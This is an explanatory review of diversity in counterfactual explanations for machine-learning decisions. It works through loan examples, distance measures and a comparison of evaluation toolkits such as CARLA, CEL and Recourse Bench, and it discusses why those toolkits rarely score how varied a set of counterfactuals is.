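# Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations: Why It Is Rarely Evaluated and How It Could Be Measured

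## What is a counterfactual explanation, and why give more than one?

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a machine-learning model to make another decision. In the usual example, a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give these figures in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. None of these aims requires the bank to explain the inner workings of its model, which may have millions of interacting parts.

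"Counterfactual" on its own means the altered input, which in this example is the same applicant with a higher income. An explainer is a method that takes a model and an input and returns one or more counterfactuals. Recourse is the set of changes a person could make to obtain the decision they want.

Some explainers return several counterfactuals for one input. Researchers who introduce these methods usually report a score for how varied the counterfactuals are, but the shared toolkits for comparing explainers mostly omit one. Whether this omission matters depends on what the variety is meant to achieve.

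### The basic objective

Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual by search. The trained model f stays fixed and the search varies the input. Write x for the original input, x′ for a candidate counterfactual, and y′ for the score the applicant would like to have. The objective is

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is a prediction loss. It is zero when the model gives x′ the desired score, and it grows as the score gets further from the desired one. The second term, d, is the distance between the candidate and the original. λ sets the weight of the prediction loss relative to this distance. In practice, one repeatedly solves for x′ and raises λ until the score is close enough.

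*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) restates the problem as minimising d(x, x′) such that f(x′) = c, where c is the desired output. It does so because, once λ is large enough to enforce the target, the original objective forms a deep, narrow valley along the decision boundary (the surface where the model's answer flips), which optimisers handle badly. The restated version is also easier to read, because it defines the counterfactual as the nearest input that gets the desired output.

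A yes only requires the score to pass a threshold, though. A squared loss keeps pulling the candidate towards a perfect score, so the search would produce larger changes than the person needs to make. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) therefore uses a loss that drops to zero once the score passes the threshold by a margin.

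### What makes a counterfactual good

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) gives current definitions of five criteria that recur in this literature. A counterfactual is valid if it changes the model's decision as intended. Proximity is how close it lies to the original input; the distance is also called cost, because a bigger change is assumed to take more effort. Sparsity is how few features change, so a counterfactual that alters only income is sparser than one that alters income, debt and occupation.

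Plausibility is how well the counterfactual fits the distribution of real data. A counterfactual that gives a 19-year-old thirty years of employment is implausible, even if the model might approve the loan. Actionability is whether the person could carry out the change, which rules out altering a birthplace or reversing a feature that can change in only one direction. A counterfactual can be plausible but not actionable. The documentation of DiCE, the software library that grew out of the work of Mothilal and colleagues, gives the example of a counterfactual that changes a person's age from 22 to 20, which nobody can do even though 20 is a possible age.

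Three of these criteria extend easily to a set of k counterfactuals. Mothilal and colleagues measure validity as the share of the k requested counterfactuals that are valid, counting duplicates once, and average proximity and sparsity over the set. Apart from the rule about duplicates, these measures don't depend on how the counterfactuals relate to one another, so three near-copies of a good counterfactual score as well as three different good ones.

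### Distances for mixed data

Everything above leans on d, and d is less innocent than it looks. Loan data mix pounds, years and categories such as type of employment. Wachter and colleagues suggest, as a first choice, adding up the absolute differences feature by feature, after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ

The MAD of income is the median gap between each person's income and the median income. If it is £10,000, a raise of £15,000 adds 1.5 to the distance between the original person and the counterfactual. If the MAD of savings is £2,000, an extra £3,000 in savings also adds 1.5. The same change therefore adds less to the distance when the feature varies a lot between people. A few extreme incomes barely affect the MAD, though they would affect a standard deviation much more. Adding absolute differences, rather than squared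 ones, also tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features.

An experiment on law students in the same paper shows how much the choice of distance affects the explanations. The model predicted first-year grades from earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, and the search looked for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distance, and race restricted to its two valid values, the search proposed a grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even absurd changes to them counted as small. With the MAD-scaled distance, the search left all five students' grade averages unchanged. It changed the exam score instead and, for the two black students, race as well.

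Categories need different treatment. Russell points out that the MAD of a two-valued feature is always zero: the median is simply the commoner value, at least half the people sit exactly on it, and so the median gap is nothing. Dividing by it is impossible. Russell substitutes a rescaled standard deviation. Mothilal and colleagues use something simpler, a mismatch score of 0 if the category stays the same and 1 if it changes. They then average rather than add, and keep the two kinds of feature apart:

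continuous distance = average over continuous features of |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ

categorical distance = share of categorical features whose value differs

The mismatch score is crude because it is the same for a move from a high-school diploma to a doctorate as for a move to a two-year college degree. Basing the score on how common each category is would also be flawed, since a new degree is hard to obtain however many other people hold one. No distance computed from the data alone measures how hard a change is for a particular person.

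### The case for several counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues doubted that the nearest counterfactual is always the right one to give. It may depend on a fact the applicant cannot alter, while a slightly more distant one involves a change they could make. The explainer has no way to know which changes are possible for the applicant. Mothilal and colleagues argue that giving several different counterfactuals makes it more likely that at least one is usable.

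In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 crowd-workers 20 refused loan applications, each with two counterfactuals, and asked which was more acceptable. Participants chose the one closer to the original application in about 63% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. That figure doesn't generalize to all pairs, because the researchers had picked pairs on which plain distance disagreed with a weighted distance of their own. Participants' rankings of how easy each feature is to change are better evidence of how much people's needs differ. One participant ranked credit score as the second easiest of the five features to change, while another ranked it as the hardest.

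An alternative is to ask people what they want, which Choudhury and colleagues later did in a two-day study with 41 participants. In their model, a person first discards counterfactuals that demand an unacceptably large change, then prefers the one with the lowest cost according to their own weights. The model predicted the preferred counterfactual with 84% accuracy. This is a real objection to giving everyone a varied set, because the argument from unknown needs holds only while those needs stay unknown. A lender who could ask each applicant to make a series of comparisons might do better with one well-chosen counterfactual, but most applicants who are refused get no such interview. In *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) accept that a set leaves the user to pick the explanation that fits and discount the rest, but they also cite a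 user study in which several counterfactuals improved comprehension and satisfaction.

Even if we knew the person's needs, the criteria would still conflict. Stefanowski calls many of the measures "not aligned and even contradictory". For example, suppose an applicant has an income of 0.40, debt of 0.60 and savings of 0.20, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The model approves applicants whose income minus debt plus savings is at least 0.30. This applicant scores 0.40 − 0.60 + 0.20 = 0, which is 0.30 too low.

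Raising income by 0.30 closes the gap, and so does improving all three features by 0.10 each. The second option is much closer in straight-line distance, at about 0.17 against 0.30, but the first is sparser because it changes only one feature. If distance is instead the sum of absolute changes, the two options tie at 0.30, as does every other way of splitting the 0.30 among the three features. An explainer that returns a single "closest" counterfactual has broken that tie somehow, perhaps through its random starting point, and the applicant sees only the result. If the sum weights income slightly more than the other two features, the closest counterfactuals don't change income at all.

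Laugel and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with closeness and plausibility. They used the Boston housing data and half-moons, an artificial set of points in two interlocking crescents. They trained a classifier on each dataset and picked one case from each at random. They measured closeness by straight-line distance, and plausibility by the density of the target class around the counterfactual. They combined the two criteria in ways other researchers had used: a weighted sum, the closest point in a sufficiently dense region, and the densest point within a limited distance. For comparison, they also optimised each criterion alone. The resulting counterfactuals were "quite scattered", in regions where different parts of the decision boundary applied.

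The demonstration plots only one case per dataset, so it cannot establish how often this happens. Two of the five answers ignore one criterion entirely, so some scatter was inevitable. The Boston plot also reduces many features to two dimensions with a technique that distorts distances. The demonstration does show that agreeing on the criteria is not enough to determine the answer. Someone must also decide how to combine them, and Laugel and colleagues found that researchers rarely defend that decision. Some explainers use a weighted sum, which requires weighing quantities with no common unit against each other. Others rank the criteria, for instance by finding the closest counterfactual first and then improving its sparsity.

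It is possible to give a single answer even when criteria conflict. Stefanowski describes a procedure that runs several explainers on the same input and discards a counterfactual if another is better on at least one criterion and no worse on the rest. If too many remain, it picks the one nearest to an ideal point, an imaginary counterfactual that is best on every criterion. Its picks were competitive with those of the best single explainers, and the user doesn't have to state any preferences. But choosing the one nearest to the ideal point still weighs the criteria against each other, now through a formula that the applicant is no more likely to see.

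The hidden choice can also mislead people about the model. In the law-student experiment, the counterfactuals for the black students included a change of race, which revealed that the prediction depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part, because each counterfactual reveals only some of the facts on which a decision depends. A person told only "raise your exam score" learns nothing about the other facts. A set of counterfactuals can reveal more of them if its members differ.

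### Variety within a set and variety across people

Three of the five law students received a counterfactual that changed only the exam score, and two received one that changed both exam score and race. The counterfactuals therefore varied from student to student, but each student received only one and had no alternatives to choose from.

Mothilal and colleagues give an example of the other kind of variety. A model predicts a low income for a 22-year-old single woman who has a high-school diploma and works 45 hours a week in a service job. Their explainer returned four counterfactuals for her alone. In one, she is 34, self-employed and has a doctorate. In another, she has been to professional school, is married and works 57 hours a week. In a third, she becomes a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. The set is varied, but it shows that varied counterfactuals are not necessarily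 actionable.

Giving several counterfactuals because a person's needs are unknown only helps if that person's own set is varied, and averages over many people can hide whether it is. DiCE can count how often each feature changes across the counterfactuals for a group of inputs. In the documentation's example with twenty people, education changed about 70% of the time and occupation about 29%. Each person may have received a mixture of options, but similar averages could arise if each person received ten near-copies of a single answer, with education changed in most people's answers and occupation in some. Conversely, if everyone received the same three good options, a comparison across people would find no variety, though each person would have a real choice. Group counterfactuals, which Stefanowski discusses, deliberately prescribe one shared change for many similar cases. A diversity score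 for sets must therefore be computed for each person before it is averaged.

The counterfactual explanations given to one person can differ in how they trade off criteria, where they lie among the possible inputs, or which actions they require. Laugel and colleagues propose this division.

### Three sets for one applicant

To compare whole sets, suppose three explainers each return three counterfactuals (k = 3) for the applicant with income 0.40, debt 0.60 and savings 0.20. We measure the distance from the applicant to each counterfactual as the sum of the absolute changes in the features. We don't divide by the MAD because all three features already share a scale from 0 to 1.

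| | Change | Income | Debt | Savings | Model score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 | – |
| A1 | income +0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A2 | income +0.32 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| A3 | income +0.34 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| B1 | income +0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B2 | debt −0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
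| B3 | savings +0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C1 | income +0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C2 | debt −0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C3 | savings +0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

All nine counterfactuals are valid because they reach the threshold of 0.30, and they are equally sparse because each changes a single feature. The mean cost is 0.32 for set A, 0.30 for set B and 0.67 for set C. A and B are almost level on these criteria, but the three counterfactuals in A all change the same feature, which an applicant on a fixed salary can't change, whereas B also includes one that changes debt and one that changes savings.

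Set C offers the same three routes as B but requires more than twice as much change on average. Its members overshoot the threshold by 0.30 or more and move each feature to the end of its range. An applicant who could halve the debt but not clear it could use B2 but not C2.

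## Which evaluation toolkits measure diversity?

Most shared benchmarks for explainers score counterfactuals one at a time, so they miss differences in diversity between sets. In the loan example, sets A and B begin with the same counterfactual, which raises income by 0.30. Scoring only the first counterfactual in each set would give both explainers the same mark, even though A offers three sizes of pay rise and B offers three different things to change.

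Shared benchmarks exist because explainers are hard to compare across the papers that introduce them. Guidotti (2022), in *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, notes that such papers typically compare a new explainer with the method of Wachter and colleagues and with variants of the new explainer. A toolkit runs many explainers on the same data and models and computes the same scores for each. Some toolkits are software libraries that other researchers can extend, while other comparisons are one-off studies. If the shared scores don't include diversity, researchers can't compare explainers on it, even if many papers report their own diversity scores.

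### Scores for one counterfactual at a time

Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021), in *CARLA*, introduced an early and widely used Python library with 11 explainers. They tested these on three datasets, covering income, reoffending and financial distress, with a small neural network and a logistic regression as the models. They used six measures:

- Cost is both the number of features that change and the total size of the changes, each divided by the number of features.
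- Constraint violation counts changes to features that the user has declared fixed, such as age or race.
- yNN looks at the five data points nearest to a counterfactual and gives the share that receive the same decision from the model. A high share suggests that real people with the desired outcome already occupy that region.
- Redundancy counts the changes that the counterfactual didn't need.
- Success rate is the share of counterfactuals that are valid.
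- Time is the average time the explainer takes to produce a result.

To measure redundancy, CARLA undoes one change at a time and checks whether the decision stays the same. Suppose a counterfactual raises the loan applicant's income by 0.30 and cuts their debt by 0.10. The applicant still scores 0.30 and gets the loan without the debt cut, so that change is redundant. The income rise is necessary because the score falls to 0.10 without it, which is too low for the loan.

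None of the six measures compares two counterfactuals for the same person, so the benchmark doesn't measure diversity. Yet one of its 11 explainers is DiCE, which Pawelczyk and colleagues describe as promoting a diverse set. DiCE was among the best explainers at changing few features and avoiding redundant changes, but diversity is what distinguishes it from a basic search. Leaving diversity unmeasured can even count against DiCE. If a benchmark requests one counterfactual, a diversity term has no effect. If it requests several and averages their distances from the original input, the term may increase that average, with no credit for the added diversity.

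In the same year, Mazzine and Martens (2021), in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, compared ten algorithms on 22 datasets, with 3,925 inputs to explain. Their overview of the algorithms has a column for diversity. It credits DiCE, which uses the distances between its counterfactuals, and MACE, which hands the search to a logic solver and can add diversity as a further requirement. But none of the study's nine metrics measures diversity. They are:

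- coverage
- sparsity, here the share of features that stay the same
- three distances: straight-line distance, distance scaled by the MAD, and Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between features
- two checks for realism, one on single values and one on combinations, such as a person with two blood types
- stability
- computing time

Mazzine and Martens use "coverage" to mean the share of inputs for which an algorithm finds a valid counterfactual, which makes the name misleading for readers interested in sets of counterfactuals. The best algorithm, CADEX, reached 90% (3,549 of 3,925 inputs), and that figure would be the same if each of those inputs had only one counterfactual.

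Stability does compare two counterfactuals for the same person, but it is 1 if two runs with the same model and input return the same counterfactual, and 0 otherwise. This is reasonable, since an applicant who asks twice should not get a different answer each time. It is also compatible with diversity, because an explainer that returned set B on every run would be both stable and varied. But an explainer that returned a random member of B each time would often fail the test, while one that always returned A1 would pass. Variation between runs is therefore a poor substitute for a varied set, and explainers that always return the same answer will do well on a benchmark that scores only stability.

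In *ReLax*, Guo, Xiong and colleagues (2024) focused on speed. Their library has nine explainers, including DiverseCF, a new implementation of DiCE's method. On a standard census dataset of about 32,000 people, DiverseCF took 3.4 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with about 2,200 seconds for the original DiCE library. They also ran the library on a dataset of about ten million people. They reported validity, proximity (how far the counterfactuals lie from the input) and running time, but not diversity.

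*CEL*, a much newer toolkit, has the same gap. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) built it to remove the differences in data splits, preprocessing and models that make published results hard to compare. It has 18 datasets and 14 methods. Ten methods explain individual cases, two look for changes that work across a whole dataset, and two look for changes that work for groups of similar cases. The benchmark reports validity, proximity, sparsity, plausibility and computing time, but not diversity. It measures plausibility by training a model of the data distribution and checking how likely each counterfactual is under that model. DiCE is again included, and again scores well for changing few features.

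Furman and colleagues say a good benchmark should be comprehensive, and cite Guidotti's survey to support measuring validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. But Guidotti's benchmark also assesses diversity.

### Scores for a whole set

Guidotti's survey catalogues about 60 explainers and benchmarks several of them. It defines an explainer as a function that returns up to k valid counterfactuals, which covers both sets and single counterfactuals (k = 1). Guidotti observes that most explainers are designed to return a single counterfactual.

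In the survey's definition of diversity, each counterfactual should change little and stay close to the original input, but the counterfactuals should differ from each other as much as possible. Guidotti illustrates this with a contrast much like the one between sets A and B.

The benchmark measures diversity along with sparsity (which Guidotti calls minimality), actionability, stability, running time and discriminative power (how well a counterfactual helps someone see why the model decided differently). No explainer did well on every measure. Guidotti warns that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate explainers and presents the results as a showcase, not a definitive ranking. Still, a broad comparison had included diversity by 2022, two years before ReLax and four before CEL.

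Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025) went further towards evaluating counterfactuals as a set. Their R package, *counterfactuals*, contains the explainers MOC, WhatIf and NICE. MOC already returned several counterfactuals, and they modified the other two to do the same. One of their reasons, which Mothilal and colleagues also give, is that users' needs are unknown. Dandl and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks, including those of Pawelczyk and colleagues and of Mazzine and Martens, mostly considered one counterfactual per method.

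Dandl and colleagues' own benchmark used six datasets, five models per dataset and ten inputs from each dataset. For each explainer, they kept only the valid counterfactuals. As in Stefanowski's procedure, they then dropped any that another one dominated, meaning that the other was better on at least one of three criteria (proximity, sparsity and plausibility) and no worse on the rest. They ranked the remaining counterfactuals on each criterion, counted them, and computed the hypervolume, a score for the whole set.

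The hypervolume metric represents each counterfactual as a point whose coordinates are its distance from the input, the number of features it changes and its distance from real data. Lower values are better for all three. The hypervolume is the size of the region between these points and the corner where every coordinate has its worst possible value. A set scores highly if its members do well on these criteria and balance them in different ways.

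Hypervolume rewards variety in trade-offs, one of the kinds of variety that Laugel and colleagues distinguish, but it can miss variety in actions. If cost and sparsity are the only criteria, sets A and B have the same hypervolume. All three members of set B have a cost of 0.30 and change one feature, so they occupy the same point. A1 occupies that point too, and A2 and A3 add nothing because they have higher costs and are no sparser. Adding plausibility as a third criterion might separate the sets, but only because some of the counterfactuals happened to lie closer to real data.

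The count of non-dominated counterfactuals does better on this example, giving one for set A and three for set B, whose members tie with each other. But near-copies can also raise this count, as a demonstration in the paper by Dandl and colleagues shows. A bank customer has applied for a loan of 12,680, and the model gives a 38.2% probability that the customer is a good credit risk. The task is to raise this to at least 60% without changing age or length of employment. MOC returned 53 counterfactuals, of which 22 were valid.

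The first three counterfactuals change only the loan amount, reducing it to 7,460, 7,054 and 6,435. Each is further from the original application than the one before but closer to real data, so none dominates another and all three count. All 22 valid counterfactuals reduce the loan amount, so a customer who needs the full 12,680 can use none of them.

The counterfactuals package can measure diversity, although Dandl and colleagues didn't report a diversity score when they compared the three explainers. R Documentation's *Counterfactuals {counterfactuals}* lists a function that evaluates a set of counterfactuals on four measures: diversity, hypervolume, and the number and share of non-dominated counterfactuals. According to the manual, diversity is measured in the feature space, so the score reflects the values that change and not just the trade-offs.

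### A separate test for four explainers

*Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these collections, with 27 explainers. Its main benchmark covers four datasets and four types of model. Not every explainer works with every model, which leaves roughly 200 combinations, each tested on up to 50 people who received an unfavourable decision. The benchmark scores one counterfactual per person on five measures: validity, straight-line distance, number of features changed, plausibility and running time.

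Recourse Bench's plausibility measure has the same name as a measure in CARLA, yNN, but is a different quantity. In CARLA, yNN is the share of neighbours with the same decision, so higher is better. In Recourse Bench, it is the average distance to the nearest training examples, so lower is better. Two toolkits that both reported "diversity" could just as easily be measuring different quantities.

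Recourse Bench does score diversity, in a separate test on one dataset of German credit applicants. Each explainer generates up to five counterfactuals per person. Ahmed and colleagues remove the invalid ones and use four measures:

- Set validity is the share of the generated counterfactuals that are valid.
- Unique fraction is the number of distinct valid counterfactuals divided by the number of valid ones.
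- Pairwise diversity is the average distance between two valid counterfactuals, taken over every pair in the set.
- Set-to-factual proximity is the average distance from the valid counterfactuals to the original input.

Pairwise diversity uses only valid counterfactuals, so an explainer can't improve its score with far-apart suggestions that don't work. However, a person with only one valid counterfactual gets no score, because there are no pairs to compare. The paper's formula measures distance by adding up absolute differences, but the results use straight-line distance, which can rank sets differently.

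Unique fraction is a weak test because it detects only exact copies. Set A would get a perfect score because its incomes of 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74 are all distinct. All four explainers in the experiment also got a perfect score. Pairwise diversity does separate A from B, but it would also give a high score to set C, whose members are far apart partly because each requires such a large change. Ahmed and colleagues include set-to-factual proximity to expose sets that are varied but require too much change, so the two measures have to be read together.

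The four explainers in this test are DiCE, EMC-COLS, CEMSP and Diverse Dist. EMC-COLS searches for sets of counterfactuals that are likely to satisfy users whose costs are unknown. CEMSP is designed to produce varied counterfactuals that change few features, and Diverse Dist. searches among existing data points. Diverse Dist. ran only on the neural network, while the other three also ran on a linear model. Diversity scores therefore exist for seven combinations of explainer and model, all on one dataset, while the main benchmark has about 200 combinations.

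Four out of 27 is a misleadingly low share, because many of the other explainers aim to return only one counterfactual and so have no set to score. It is fairer to count only the explainers that Ahmed and colleagues associate with diversity. Their overview appears to mark about eight, including DiCE, EMC-COLS and CEMSP but, oddly, not Diverse Dist. That would leave about five explainers that are marked for diversity but have no diversity score.

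Ahmed and colleagues also tried to reproduce the main claims of the papers that introduced the 27 explainers. The papers behind all four explainers in the diversity test made claims about varied sets, so the reproductions help show how individual papers differ from the shared benchmarks. Where the original figures were available, Ahmed and colleagues counted a figure as reproduced if their own result was within 15% of it. They reproduced 59 of 70 figures for EMC-COLS, 10 of 14 for CEMSP and 57 of 132 for Diverse Dist. The figures they did not reproduce included diversity scores for both EMC-COLS and CEMSP. Many of the distances for Diverse Dist. changed with the optimisation settings.

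The DiCE test had no original figures to compare against, so it checked only the direction of the effect. On data about reoffending, DiCE produced more diverse sets of counterfactuals than versions without its diversity term or with random starting points, and nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid.

The papers that introduce methods that produce sets of counterfactuals report diversity, but their scores can't replace a shared score. They come from different measures and experiments, and some are hard to reproduce.

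### How accurate is "rarely evaluated"?

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) hosts the VXAI catalogue (2025), a collection of metrics for evaluating explanations that includes an entry on diversity. According to the entry, several counterfactuals for one case should offer distinct and meaningful alternatives. It lists two common measures, the average distance between pairs of counterfactuals and the number of pairs further apart than a chosen threshold. It attributes both to papers from 2020, including that of Mothilal and colleagues, so both were available before CARLA appeared.

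Some papers also compare set-producing methods outside the shared toolkits. For example, *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) compares several versions of DiCE with Alibi, another explanation library.

RobustX tests whether counterfactuals remain valid when the model or data change, and Furman and colleagues consider it too narrow to serve as a general benchmark. CounterfactualExplanations.jl is a collection of explainers for the Julia programming language. Ahmed and colleagues describe both packages as useful for generating counterfactuals but lacking the common procedure and range of datasets needed for systematic comparison. It is unclear from these descriptions whether either package can compute a diversity score, so neither is evidence for or against the claim that diversity is rarely evaluated.

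The remaining toolkits and studies compare as follows. The fifth column gives the number of counterfactuals that the measures take into account at once.

| Toolkit or study | Year | Explainers | Measures | Counterfactuals scored together | Diversity score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, by Pawelczyk and colleagues | 2021 | 11 | cost, constraint violation, yNN, redundancy, success rate, time | 1 | no |
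| Benchmark by Mazzine and Martens | 2021 | 10 | success rate, sparsity, three distances, two realism checks, stability, time | 1, except for stability, which compares 2 (one from each of two runs) | no |
| Survey by Guidotti | 2022 | about 60 surveyed, several tested | sparsity, actionability, stability, diversity, discriminative power, time | a set, for diversity | yes |
| ReLax, by Guo and colleagues | 2024 | 9 | validity, proximity, time | 1 | no |
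| R package by Dandl and colleagues | 2025 | 3 | proximity, sparsity, plausibility, non-dominated count, hypervolume, time | a set of any size | in the software, but not in the published benchmark |
| CEL, by Furman and colleagues | 2026 | 14 | validity, proximity, sparsity, plausibility, time | 1 | no |
| Recourse Bench, by Ahmed and colleagues: main benchmark | 2026 | 27 | validity, proximity, sparsity, plausibility, time | 1 | no |
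| Recourse Bench: diversity test | 2026 | 4 | set validity, unique fraction, pairwise diversity, set-to-factual proximity, time | up to 5 | yes |

Of these seven projects, only Guidotti's includes diversity among its main published scores. Recourse Bench measures it only in a side test, the R package offers it as an option, and the other four leave it out. Diversity is therefore rarely among the scores a person would normally see when choosing between explainers, although papers that introduce set-producing methods evaluate it more often. There is no clear trend towards toolkits including it, since one of the two from 2026 scores diversity and the other doesn't.

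## Why is diversity so often left out?

Neither Pawelczyk and colleagues nor Furman and colleagues explain why their benchmarks, CARLA and CEL, have no diversity score. Researchers state some likely reasons when they discuss counterfactuals in general, others are visible in formulas and code, and the rest are inferences.

### The search for one best answer

The best-documented reason is that the standard problem is to find the nearest input that gets the desired decision, so an explainer can stop once it has found one counterfactual.

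Asking for k points doesn't produce variety. If we minimise the total distance of k points from the original input, the solution is k copies of the nearest counterfactual, because replacing any more distant point with it lowers the total. (If several points tie for best, any mixture of them will do, including k copies of one.) Laugel and colleagues therefore write a different problem for sets:

{e₁*, …, eₖ*} = argmin of agg( Σᵢ pen(eᵢ), φ(div(e₁, …, eₖ)) )

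Here "argmin" means the set that makes the expression smallest, and pen is a penalty for each counterfactual, usually its distance from the original input. The function div scores the set's diversity, φ turns a high score into a low penalty, and agg combines this diversity penalty with the total distance. Someone has to choose div, φ and agg. Explainers without a diversity term sometimes return different answers because their search involves chance, but Laugel and colleagues note that those answers can still be close together.

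This explains why many explainers return one counterfactual, but not why a benchmark that includes DiCE doesn't measure diversity, which DiCE was built to add.

### One row in, one row out

The toolkits' formulas and code mostly pair each person with one counterfactual. CARLA's cost measure takes one original and one counterfactual, and its yNN formula has one counterfactual per person. CEL stores the originals in one array and the counterfactuals in another, then passes both to its metrics. According to CEL's user guide, *Generating Counterfactuals*, the results for explainers that work on groups can also record which group a counterfactual belongs to. The results have no field to record that several counterfactuals belong to the same person.

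The guide lists a parameter for the number of counterfactuals per input, so CEL's developers considered sets of counterfactuals. But the code on *DICE*, CEL's documentation page for its version of DiCE, requests one counterfactual by default, although a table on the same page gives the default as five. The code also keeps only one row for each original input, however many counterfactuals it requests.

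Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledged that DiCE can return a set of counterfactuals, but chose to generate one per person. They still searched for the best weights for proximity and diversity. In DiCE's current source code, the diversity term is zero when the user requests only one counterfactual. If the version in CARLA worked the same way, tuning the diversity weight had no effect.

They treated AR (Actionable Recourse), an explainer for linear models, similarly. The smallest change it suggested often failed to alter the decision, so they had AR compute 150 possible changes per person and searched those for small ones that worked. They therefore had a large set of changes for each person but used it only to find a small one that worked.

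Diversity is also hard to report for explainers that return one counterfactual. The average distance between counterfactuals is undefined because there are no pairs to compare. DiCE's code sets it to zero, which would give an explainer that returns one good counterfactual the same diversity score as one that returns five identical copies. A diversity column would therefore be blank or meaningless for most rows in a typical benchmark.

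This may have discouraged researchers from evaluating diversity, though that is an inference, and it would be a poor reason. Pawelczyk and colleagues already print dashes where AR found no valid counterfactuals in the reoffending data. Furman and colleagues compare explainers for individuals, groups and whole datasets separately, and could do the same for explainers that return sets.

CEval, a Python package by Bayrak and Bach (2024), deals with both problems. It scores counterfactuals supplied by the user, and two of its 14 metrics measure diversity. The user declares whether an explainer gives one counterfactual per person or several. If it gives several, an extra column records which person each one is for. CEval reports a dash for metrics that don't apply.

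So the fix can be as small as one more column, but a toolkit that accepts several counterfactuals may not compare them with each other. *Performance Evaluation*, from the documentation of the Julia package CounterfactualExplanations, shows how to evaluate several DiCE counterfactuals at once, yet the default measures are only validity, distance and redundancy.

### What variety costs

Benchmarks reward counterfactuals for being close to the original input, and making a set more varied can move its members farther away. In the loan example, the members of set C are 1.33 apart on average, compared with 0.60 for set B, again measured by adding up absolute changes. But C's members are also farther from the original application, at an average distance of 0.67 compared with 0.30 for B.

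There is a general limit behind these numbers. Two counterfactuals a and b can't be further apart than the route from one to the other through the original input x:

d(a, b) ≤ d(a, x) + d(x, b)

Averaging this over every pair in a set gives

average distance between members ≤ 2 × average cost

Set B reaches the limit, since 0.60 is twice 0.30. Any set with a larger average distance must therefore require larger changes than B. Set C also reaches the limit, so its extra spread comes entirely from larger changes.

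Below the limit, a set can become more varied without a higher average cost. Set A has an average cost of 0.32 and its members are only about 0.03 apart, so replacing A with B increases the spread and lowers the average cost. This is possible because B's three members are tied as the closest valid counterfactuals. Adding one that was not also tied would raise the average, since it would have to be farther away. If the distance measure gave changes to savings double weight, B3's cost would be 0.60 and B's average would rise to 0.40. A benchmark that scored only average cost would then rank A above B.

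The CEval documentation has an example with DiCE on census data. Going from one counterfactual per person to several raised the average distance from 0.11 to 0.152 and the share of features changed from 0.32 to 0.347, while validity fell from 90% to 86.7%. Those three measures got worse, but the average number of unnecessary changes improved from 0.80 to 0.73. This is a software demonstration, so it illustrates the trade-off but is weak evidence of its usual size.

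DiCE's code makes the trade-off between proximity and diversity explicit by adding a penalty for distance and subtracting a reward for diversity. Laugel and colleagues observe that researchers rarely balance proximity against other goals, and usually minimise distance, giving up a little proximity only when they must. This focus might lead a benchmark built around proximity to neglect diversity, but that is an inference about motives. CEL provides evidence against it by measuring plausibility, even though plausibility also conflicts with proximity. For example, SACE, one of the explainers in CEL, stays closest to realistic data but produces some of the most distant counterfactuals.

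A set of counterfactuals can also take longer to compute than a single one. By default, DiCE's search runs for at least 500 steps and stops before 5,000 only if the loss has settled and every counterfactual in the set is valid, so one invalid counterfactual can prolong the whole search. At each step, the code runs the model on all k candidates and, with the default diversity formula, fills a k × k table of their similarities. Other explainers find one counterfactual at a time and have to search again for each new one.

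Running time is probably a minor reason for leaving diversity out, and nobody gives it as one. Furman and colleagues included CEGP, an explainer that took 474 seconds on average, even though they consider it impractical for large-scale use.

### No agreed definition

Laugel and colleagues describe the definitions of diversity as numerous and sometimes conflicting. They list 33 methods that can return several counterfactuals. By their classification, 24 of these vary the feature values, six vary the actions a person would take, and four vary the trade-off between criteria. (One method, MOC, counts under both feature values and criteria.)

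A toolkit that adopted the most common definition of diversity, a spread of feature values, would be using the one they find hardest to justify. They argue that such a spread doesn't directly meet any need users have expressed, though it can stand in for a variety of actions or help a developer debug a model.

After choosing a kind of diversity, an evaluator still has to choose a formula. DiCE's code has three. Two use a determinant, a single number computed from the table of similarities between counterfactuals, and the third uses an average over pairs. The DFKI catalogue has a fourth, a pair count for which the evaluator must also set a threshold.

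The number of counterfactuals also matters, because Laugel and colleagues warn that many explainers produce near-duplicates when set to generate more. A toolkit can't set the same number for every method, since in seven of the 33 methods the algorithm partly or fully determines it.

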